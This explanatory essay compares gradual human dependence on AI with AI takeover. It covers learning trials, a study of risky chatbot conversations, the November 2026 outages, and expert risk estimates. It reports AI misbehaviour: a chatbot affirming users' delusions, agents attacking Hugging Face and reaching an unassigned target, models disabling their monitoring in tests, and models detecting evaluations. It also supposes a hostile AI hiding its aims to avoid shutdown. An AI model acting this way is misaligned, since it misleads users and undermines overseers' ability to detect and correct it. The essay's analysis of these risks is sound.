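The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. The trial involved 7,200 students over three semesters, and Bastani was one of the researchers. The team helped lecturers design their own tools instead of giving every class the same chatbot. Some lecturers built coaches that answered questions with questions, and others had students interview simulated clients. The team randomly chose which classes got their tools immediately and which waited a term.

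Students in the classes with AI did better in exams taken without it, mostly on paper and under supervision. The gain was between 0.26 and 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of analysis. The smaller gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

The estimate is consistent with anything from almost no gain to a very large one, though, because whole classes rather than individual students were assigned to use AI, and only some of the 55 classes could be included in the exam results. Nearly all the courses were in applied science and technology. Many students in the other classes probably used chatbots on their own. If so, the trial shows that well-designed AI is better than whatever students would otherwise have done, but not that they learn more with AI than without it.

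Smaller trials also suggest that guidance matters. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering material. Students who used AI with a structured method for questioning it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a later test than those who had only lecture slides. Students who used AI however they liked did about as well as the slides group.

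In another trial, 69 young people learned to program over ten sessions. Those with AI did far better during the sessions, by 1.67 standard deviations, but did about as well as the rest on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. Using AI had not set them back, but a teacher who had watched only the sessions would have thought they had learned much more than the others.

AI therefore need not damage people's skills if they still do the thinking, but many would rather not. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey in which 54 per cent of science and technology students used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers. A university can build a tutor that does not give answers, but students can still get them from another chatbot.

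### Asking a chatbot how to live

People also take personal problems to AI, and there is no exam to show whether their judgement has suffered. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three dangers:

- the conversation could leave someone with false beliefs
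- someone let the AI make moral judgements for them
- someone let the AI take over personal decisions or actions

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. In some of these, Claude told people they were right to believe they were prophets or were being followed by spies. At a rate of 0.076 per cent, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried this risk.

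Milder problems were much more common in conversations about people's private lives. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some people asked Claude to write every message they sent to a romantic partner, and it supplied the wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. A few seemed unable to manage an ordinary day on their own, and asked whether to shower or eat first.

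These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message may send it, be glad he did, and write the next one himself. The researchers found signs of actual harm less often. In about one conversation in 2,000, someone had apparently come to believe something false, and in about one in 5,500, someone had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it immediately, typically with complaints like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

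The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than average. They gave lower ratings when they had acted on the advice and regretted it. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. As in Nadia's case, satisfaction seems to be a poor guide to people's freedom.

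This matters commercially because companies use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an AI into taking over, the scoring model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged answers in which the AI did so.

The study's main weakness is that it examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone over time. It also covered only one company's product. AI models classified the conversations, though their classifications were usually close to those of human judges when the researchers compared them. Risky conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the reason is unclear. Users may have become more dependent, or just more willing to talk about their problems.

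### Four failures in five days

Organisations can depend on a system for years without noticing how much, until it stops. Between 12 and 16 November 2026, four large American systems failed. The causes below are the ones that companies and officials gave, as Outlook India reported them:

| System | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from 12 November | Disruption to Outlook, Teams and other services | A software defect, extra traffic after a network change, and reduced server capacity |
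| Air traffic control, 13 November | A halt to departures across the country | An overloaded communications network after work on a router |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Delayed payments | A software bug in the bank's own hardware system |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Departures delayed for about an hour and 40 minutes | Trouble with a system that calculates an aircraft's weight; no underlying cause given |

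The halt to flights did the most damage, and investigators have said the most about it. It began at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing an old copper line with optical fibre. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that a technician had tried and failed to install a router there in October. The technician came back on 13 November. A fault in the fibre line interfered with the router's settings, but the technician carried on, and a flood of messages went out over the backup line.

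Older equipment elsewhere in the network was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. It became unstable, and controllers at 17 of the country's 22 regional centres began to lose radio and radar signals intermittently. The FAA stopped departures for almost five hours. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to Reuters figures in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The halt did not cause all of those cancellations.

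About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the shutdown began, and all of them landed safely. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reports that some radio and radar kept working throughout, and that medical, police and military flights continued. Controllers and pilots also had procedures for such an emergency. The fallback therefore protected lives very well, but by grounding almost everyone else.

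The backup equipment helped much less. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that controllers had trouble with both their primary and backup lines, and a backup is of little use if the same flood of messages can reach it.

The other failures were easier to cope with because people had alternatives. Bank of America and Citigroup said their services were working while JPMorgan's payments were late. United's regional flights and its aircraft already in the air continued as normal.

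Three weeks later, people were still arguing about who was at fault for the halt to flights. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators on 2 December that the router was sound and that L3Harris had set it up wrongly. He asked his department's inspector general to investigate both the company and the FAA's supervision of it.

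### Was AI to blame?

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin based his suggestion about superintelligence on an unnamed contact's theory that programs able to write and repair their own code could be overwhelming older systems. He offered no evidence. He said the government's cybersecurity agency considered the incidents unrelated, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026).

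Mullin's use of the term "super intelligence" made the claim sound more dramatic than it was. Vasile (2026) explains in *Mullin: Wave of Tech Failures May Be Linked to AI* that the Trump administration uses it for AI in general.

Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of its failure. Bedford said investigators had found no evidence that anything related to AI was involved in the halt to flights (Iseminger, 2026, *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause*). The FAA had recently begun using an AI tool to help plan air traffic, but officials and the tool's developer said it was not involved. The later findings, including those Reuters reported from the December hearings, are about the router, how L3Harris installed it, and poor monitoring of the network.

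Mullin was right that new equipment in Arkansas overwhelmed old equipment elsewhere, but a router doesn't need any intelligence to send the same message over and over. A country can be badly dependent on machines that have no intelligence. The last halt on this scale, in 2023, happened because contract workers accidentally deleted some files, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

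### Repairing a system and doing without it

The FAA got its network working again the same evening. L3Harris cut off the site in Arkansas and a second one in Texas, and on about 60 similar routers the FAA turned off the function that had caused the flood. This shows that the FAA could repair the network quickly, but not that it could manage without the network.

In some ways, the FAA could not go back. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy said the copper line in Arkansas had to be replaced because it was due to be discontinued. Similarly, the insurance office could not keep hiring from a college course that had closed.

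Changing contractors would also be hard. Duffy told senators that switching might be riskier than staying with L3Harris. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports his complaint that he could not get the company's records of the failure "because they own it". L3Harris disputes this and says FAA officials had been able to read the records at its headquarters since the day after the failure.

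The government was far too dependent on L3Harris, but elected politicians were still in charge. Within three weeks, they had questioned Bedford and Duffy in public, and Duffy had admitted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better. He proposed paying another company to watch the network, and Congress could decide whether to fund a new one.

### Haven't people always relied on tools?

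In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian king who rejects the invention of writing because he thinks it will make people forgetful. He had a point, since hardly anyone today can recite a long epic from memory. But writing also let people learn from those who had died centuries earlier and hold rulers to written laws.

Electricity is an even better example for anyone who thinks worries about AI are overblown. People depend on it as heavily as on wheat or water mains without being enslaved. They stopped making candles and gained refrigerators, lifts and X-rays. On this view, AI is another useful tool, and the skills people lose to it will mostly be ones they no longer need.

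*Who's in Charge?* partly agrees. For example, it doesn't think someone with satellite navigation loses power by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. On its account, losing a skill matters when people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Most people could therefore forget long division without much harm, but it matters if an endoscopist stops noticing growths, at least while the AI still misses some.

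People can also recover a lost skill if they decide they need it. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, then started again in the 2010s because it was worried that an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation. It could do this because there were still textbooks, sextants and people who knew how to use them. The old methods also still worked, unlike at the insurance office, where the rules had changed.

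Several common complaints about AI also apply to electricity. People cannot easily do without it, a few companies supply it, and everyone gets worse at what they used to do by hand. These problems don't make AI a new kind of threat. People can hold electricity companies to account, and hospitals have regularly tested backup generators. AI would need similar accountability and backups, such as having people practice the skills it replaces. In 2013, for example, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because it was concerned that constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover from an emergency.

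AI is different because it can replace judgement. Someone who uses a calculator still decides which sum to do and has a rough idea of what the answer should be. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may get a verdict on his character, a decision and a message to send him. If the verdict is wrong, she needs her own judgement to notice, but she has stopped using it. The programmers who did worst at finding errors after working with AI had a similar problem.

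People have handed over their judgement to priests, lawyers and doctors before. *Who's in Charge?* compares a chatbot to a doctor, who controls which medicines a patient can have and knows far more about them. Medicine deals with this imbalance by training doctors in ethics and respecting patients' right to refuse treatment. Patients can also ask another doctor, but a second chatbot may give a less independent opinion, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

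The other difference is that AI can act in more ways than a machine like a thermostat, which can only turn the heating on and off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found their own way to a target that nobody had given them. If people forget how to do a job and the machine that does it breaks down, they have to repair it or relearn the job. If the machine is an agent doing something they don't want, they may have to stop it first, with fewer people who understand what it is doing.

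### From lost skills to lost power

The experiments measured how well individuals, such as doctors looking for adenomas, worked without AI after using it for an hour, a few months or at most a few years. They did not measure whether workers could still win a strike or voters could still change a policy. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose that power and governments will be able to ignore them. The November failures don't measure this either, and no one has found that AI caused them.

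People who lose skills could still lose power as a result. If every endoscopist in a country became unable to work without one company's AI, the company could double its price and hospitals would have to pay. If it then wanted weaker safety rules, health ministers might find it hard to refuse. But the company's power would depend on how quickly doctors could relearn the skill and whether another company sold a similar program. The Polish study did not look at either.

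Better evidence would come from organisations that have tried to stop using AI. In the Norwegian trial, a small example, doctors switched the AI off and went on examining patients about as well as before. But they had planned to switch it off from the start, they still had all their old equipment, and the AI had only highlighted things for them to look at.

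## Which is the greater risk, gradual dependence or takeover?

The fair comparison is between takeover and gradual disempowerment, in which people depend on AI so much that they can no longer change how their society runs. Some doctors, students and programmers already depend on AI, and no AI has ever taken over a country. This doesn't show that gradual disempowerment is the greater risk, because people can rely on AI for particular tasks, as a student might for algebra, without losing control of their country.

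| | Dependence that ends in disempowerment | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Mild dependence is already here; experts disagree about whether it will go this far | Experts disagree; it would take more capable AI than today's |
| Severity | From comfort without influence to poverty or extinction | From comfortable captivity to extinction |
| Speed | Years or decades, perhaps with a sudden end | Perhaps days, possibly after long hidden preparation |
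| Warning signs | Many, but each looks like an ordinary saving | Perhaps none from an AI that hides its aims well |
| Reversibility | Easy at first, harder every year | Very hard once it has succeeded |
| Who gains from letting it happen | Nearly everyone, at first | Almost nobody, though developers profit from taking the risk |
| Would alignment prevent it? | Not by itself | Largely, if it worked on every powerful system |

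### Severity, speed and motive

Either process could end with nobody left alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* distinguishes between extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and permanent disempowerment. Avoiding one does not guarantee avoiding the others. A takeover could quickly lead to any of the three, while dependence leads most naturally to permanent disempowerment, and only if people have no realistic way back. Takeover is therefore probably worse on average, though a lot depends on what happens afterwards. For example, people living under a kind AI might eat better than people who had slowly been priced out of farmland by data centres.

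*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares sudden and gradual loss of control with two historical events. Its example of sudden loss is the coup in Chile on 11 September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had gained votes in a congressional election. Its example of gradual loss is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped to wipe almost a trillion dollars off American shares, which rebounded within half an hour. Traders had spent years handing their work to those programs, so the crash shows that dependence can build up slowly and still end in sudden failure.

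Both precedents give more reason for hope than the dangers they illustrate. Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, lost a referendum in 1988, and his fellow commanders refused to help him ignore the result. The flash crash reversed after an automatic safeguard on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. An AI in power might have no commanders who could refuse to help it, and a society that had grown dependent on AI over decades might not have maintained a working safeguard.

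Gradual dependence gives plenty of warning, but people are unlikely to see danger in a change that saves an office £30,000. A takeover might give no warning if the AI were clever enough to hide its plans. Less clever systems do give themselves away, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Developers can learn from such failures, but retraining a system could just make it better at hiding its plans.

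The difference in motive is just as important. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so a company that discovered one in progress would have good reason to stop it. Each step toward dependence saves money, usually for the people who would have to stop it. A few people might still deliberately help an AI escape human control, out of malice, because they think machines deserve more freedom, or because they have become attached to a chatbot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns that people could lose control by choosing to release AI agents that act very independently.

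Alignment would remove the main motive for a takeover. It would do less to prevent dependence, because even a perfectly obedient AI makes it cheaper to do without people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that competition favours whoever prioritises gaining power, which could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

### What the estimates cover

Nobody has measured the chance of either outcome. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives no probability for loss of control, which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could end in extinction. Others consider that implausible because they expect that AI will never be capable enough or that monitoring will catch it in time.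 The report found early signs of the necessary abilities in current systems, but not at a level that would make loss of control possible.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer control important parts of society. These roughly match takeover and gradual disempowerment. The evidence on the two is uneven, because researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model disables its monitoring, as some models have done, but they can't test a whole society this way. Bengio and colleagues describe the idea that many small losses of individual autonomy could add up to a failure of society as highly speculative, and say there are no good methods for detecting it.

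Their review came out in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The Singapore document, from August, repeats the judgement that AI is not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, but it cites the February review for this, so it is not an independent judgement that takes the attack into account.

Surveys provide numbers, but not separate ones for the two risks. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because some people gave very high figures. The survey is now three years old, and it cannot show which of the two risks researchers fear more, because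 someone who expects machines to seize power and someone who expects a long, comfortable decline could both have answered 20 per cent.

The answer depends a great deal on who is asked. More than two years later, the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put the question, with a few words added, to their audience. The average answer before the event began was 50.5 per cent. People who spend an evening hearing about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

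Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that people who give a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe. Paul Christiano's entry, for example, is 46 per cent, the probability he gave in *My views on "doom"* (2023) that humanity will irreversibly spoil its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of AI takeover at 22 per cent.

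| Whose estimate | Date | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned AI seeking power | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, revised | 2022 | The same | Over 10% |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | AI causing extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) |

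The figures for takeover come from two people who have thought about it for years, and one of them doubled his estimate within about a year. The figures are useful as a record of what informed people believe, but they are not measurements, and averaging them would not produce one. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on misaligned power-seeking in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that it poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to be sure that there is no risk, but they don't prove that the risk is large.

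### Does takeover come first?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects gradual disempowerment even if developers solve alignment, divides the future into two phases. In the first, people have to align AI and prevent anyone from using it to cause a catastrophe. In his view, if they succeed and avoid a takeover, they then face gradual disempowerment in the second phase, when they must stay in charge of systems that are better than they are at almost everything.

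Ranking the two risks is less informative than it looks, because gradual loss of control can happen only if there is no takeover first. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 30 per cent, and people who avoid one have a 50 per cent chance of losing control gradually. Gradual loss is then the likelier outcome overall, at 35 per cent. If the chance of a takeover is 60 per cent, the overall chance of gradual loss falls to 20 per cent, even though it is still 50 per cent for people who avoid a takeover. Two people can therefore agree on how likely gradual loss is without a takeover and still rank the risks in opposite orders.

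*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* ranks takeover as the greater risk for a different reason. The post argues that the most convincing stories of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over the rest. It considers stories with neither feature much less worrying. Its 2025 guess is that they are about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misalignment, though this estimate covers only outcomes in which everyone loses power.

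The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might help them get more of what they want, so refusing its help could be a grave mistake. This is a good argument for delegating decisions to an AI that people can dismiss, but it is much weaker if they can't, because they would have no remedy if they had misjudged the AI.

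Mowshowitz thinks people could pass the point of no return long before they notice any harm. He quotes the researcher David "Davidad" Dalrymple, who suggested that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away but extinction ten to twenty, because robots are so hard to build. Mowshowitz published this in early 2025, so the earliest of those dates has passed. He allows that we may already have passed the point of no return. It is hard to see what evidence could disprove this, and the claim should carry little weight until somebody says what people would observe if it were true.

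Other writers doubt both risks. They belong to the last of three camps described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The first camp expects whoever builds superintelligence to keep control of it and dominate everyone else. The second expects humanity to lose control, whether AI seizes power suddenly or people hand it over gradually. The third expects AI to do much of people's work without overturning civilisation, and people to remain part of the economy, at least as owners and customers. This camp still worries about unemployment, concentrated wealth and officials who blame the computer for their decisions.

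If the third camp is right, takeover won't happen, but hospital staff could still forget how to work without their software. Mild dependence is the safer prediction because it requires only what AI can already do. Full disempowerment, in which people lose their bargaining power everywhere, would require AI to replace them in nearly all important work, which is far beyond what it can do now. Anyone who thinks takeover is far-fetched because AI will never be good enough should be almost as sceptical about full disempowerment.

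### How much does slowness help?

The best reason to fear gradual disempowerment less than takeover is that it gives people time to correct their mistakes, though that time is useful only if they keep the ability to correct them.

Suppose a society is drifting towards disempowerment but has a 10 per cent chance each year of changing course, perhaps through an election or a wave of strikes. The chance that it fails to do so 20 years in a row is about 12 per cent, so the chance that it changes course within 20 years is about 88 per cent.

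Now suppose that the yearly chance of changing course starts at 10 per cent but shrinks by a tenth every year as people lose skills and strikes lose their effect. It falls to 9 per cent in the second year and about 1.4 per cent by the twentieth. The chance of changing course within 20 years is then only about 60 per cent. Even with unlimited time, it would never get above about 64 per cent, slightly less than the 65 per cent that society would have after just ten years at a constant 10 per cent.

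The chance could also grow. If mounting evidence of harm made it a tenth larger every year, the society would be more than 99 per cent likely to change course within 20 years. All these figures are invented, but they help explain the disagreement between Kulveit and Jedlička. Kulveit and his colleagues describe a society in which the chance shrinks, whereas the resistance that Jedlička expects could make it grow, at least for a while.

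There is some evidence that people become worse at correcting AI because they make too little effort or trust it too much, even before their skills have had time to fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI, some of them wrong. People were less likely to fix the mistakes if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. However, most people care much less about labelling data than about keeping their job or their vote, so they might make more effort when those are at stake.

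People facing a takeover would probably get fewer chances than people facing gradual dependence, but every year beforehand in which developers can still inspect an AI, retrain it or switch it off is another chance to avoid the takeover. The danger is that those chances disappear all at once, without anyone knowing in advance when.

### How each risk affects the other

Dependence makes it more expensive to switch off an AI that might be dangerous. Suppose an AI schedules operations for a group of hospitals, and officials suspect that it is hiding something. Switching it off would cost £10 million in delays, while leaving it on would cost £1 billion if it turned out to be dangerous. The officials should switch it off if they think the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 per cent. Ten years later, nobody remembers how to schedule operations by hand, and switching it off would cost £300 million.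 By the same reasoning, they should now leave it on until they think the chance is above 30 per cent. A hostile AI could therefore stay switched on for years while under suspicion, without having to resist anyone.

Bengio and colleagues list three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk of losing control: how critical the systems it works with are, what resources and channels it can access, and what it has permission to do. A society that grows dependent on AI usually increases all three. A customer service chatbot would have great difficulty copying itself to a new computer, but an agent that manages a company's cloud computing already has the means to rent one.

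Dependence may also make a takeover harder to see coming. Bengio and colleagues report the concern that people whose own judgement has declined will be worse at overseeing AI in critical industries. A grid operator who has never balanced supply and demand herself might not notice when an AI's explanation for a strange decision makes no sense.

A frightening incident could slow the drift into dependence. After the July attack, OpenAI changed how it trained its models, and California later took the company to court. Neither response was aimed at dependence, but a public that had become wary of AI agents might hesitate to put one in charge of a hospital.

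The public's reaction could matter even if it were mistaken. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, it fails, even if it was sound to begin with. Similarly, a politician who wrongly blamed superintelligence for a faulty router could set off a real backlash against AI. But after three or four false alarms, people might dismiss a genuine warning.

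An incident might even increase dependence. If hostile agents attacked a bank faster than its staff could respond, the bank would probably buy an AI to defend itself and give that AI wide powers to act without approval. Its customers might be safer, but the staff would understand even less of what was happening on their network.

### Remedies for takeover

Chin argues that developers should prevent sudden loss of control early, while they are still building the AI, for example by halting work on a model that comes close to dangerous levels of skill at automated research. This works less well against gradual loss, which results from the general competence that customers want. Most efforts to prevent gradual loss therefore have to come later, by managing how people bring AI into society and ensuring that those it displaces can still meet their needs.

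Alignment research aims to remove the motive for a takeover. Some researchers train models on more varied tasks so that they don't learn the wrong lesson, and some look inside them for signs of trouble. Others are trying to build systems that make predictions without pursuing goals of their own, which could help supervise AI agents. Bengio and colleagues call some of this work promising, but alignment remains an unsolved scientific problem.

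Outside evaluators can catch what a developer overlooks or would rather not report. Their main difficulty is that models can now often detect when they are being tested. An evaluator who is given only the finished model may learn only how it behaves when tested, so it is better if they can also examine its training and its behaviour in ordinary use.

A slower pace would give researchers and evaluators more time, provided that competitors slowed down too. It would be difficult to check whether they had. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors solved a similar problem under a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No similar instrument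 can show whether an AI model will cause harm. AI also changes so fast that the systems covered by a treaty could be out of use by the time negotiators finish it.

### Remedies for dependence

The most direct remedy is to keep practising. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. A hospital could switch off its colonoscopy AI for one day a month and compare what its doctors find with what they used to find. This would help the doctors keep their skill and show the hospital if they were losing it.

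Drills without AI could sometimes harm patients. If the loss of AI explains why the less experienced Norwegian doctors found fewer growths after they stopped using it, a day without it would mean missing growths in about three of every hundred patients. The hospital could reduce the harm by having a second doctor watch, or by letting the AI check the recording afterwards. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues recognise that people use AI because it is convenient, so making them work without it takes away some of the benefit and goes against their incentives.

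For individual practice to help, the institution also needs equipment that works without the AI, written procedures, and enough staff to keep a basic service going. Most of the experts who answered a survey for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) wanted institutions to build something like this on a large scale. The survey shows that the idea is popular among people who study technology, but not that it works. About a quarter of the respondents said a chatbot had helped them write their answers.

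People also need to be able to appeal an AI's decisions to a human who can overturn them. Mowshowitz is pessimistic about this. He asks what a human supervisor can contribute if she doesn't understand what is happening, knows that her judgement is worse than the AI's, and expects to lose her job if she slows things down. He suggests that rules against AI owning property may not work any better, since many people would agree to own property on its behalf.

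His objections apply most strongly to a law that relies on one tired supervisor to oversee a superintelligence. They apply less strongly to votes that are still binding, such as a council's vote to cancel a contract or a parliament's vote to refuse a budget. Voters can see that their benefits have stopped without understanding every decision. But whoever ignores the vote has to face real consequences, which is a reason to write such powers into contracts and constitutions while governments and companies still need people's work.

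### Shared remedies and trade-offs

Tested fallbacks help with both risks. They protect patients if an AI fails, and they reduce the cost of switching off one that misbehaves. In the hospital example, reviving manual scheduling would reduce that cost from £300 million towards £10 million, so officials could act on a much weaker suspicion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly argues that the same institutions may be needed both to prevent a disaster and to recover from one. An engineer who can run the grid by hand is also more likely to notice when its AI behaves oddly.

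Limiting what AI may do in critical places also helps with both risks. If an agent can recommend changes to a power station but not make them, it has less opportunity to seize control, and the staff have to keep making decisions. Bengio and colleagues point out that people also give up some of the benefits of AI this way. An agent that has to wait for approval might be too slow to prevent a blackout.

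Slower AI development gives schools, unions and courts time to adjust and researchers time to work on alignment. But stopping the development of new models would not stop companies from using existing ones. Mowshowitz thinks stopping that use would be much harder, because so many companies and individuals would have to hold back when each could gain by continuing.

Other remedies reduce one risk but increase the other. If alignment research succeeds, people will have good reason to trust AI and will probably hand over more of their work to it. Restricting the most capable models to a few licensed companies would make the models easier to inspect, but it would also give those companies more power over everyone who depended on them.

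Monitoring presents the most awkward trade-off. Developers increasingly want to use AI to watch other AI, since no human could read tens of thousands of messages a week. This may be the only way to catch a dangerous agent in time, but it adds another system that people can't easily check or do without. A power company that uses one AI to watch another could keep a few engineers who can read the raw data. It could occasionally plant a fault, without telling either AI, and see whether the engineers find it.
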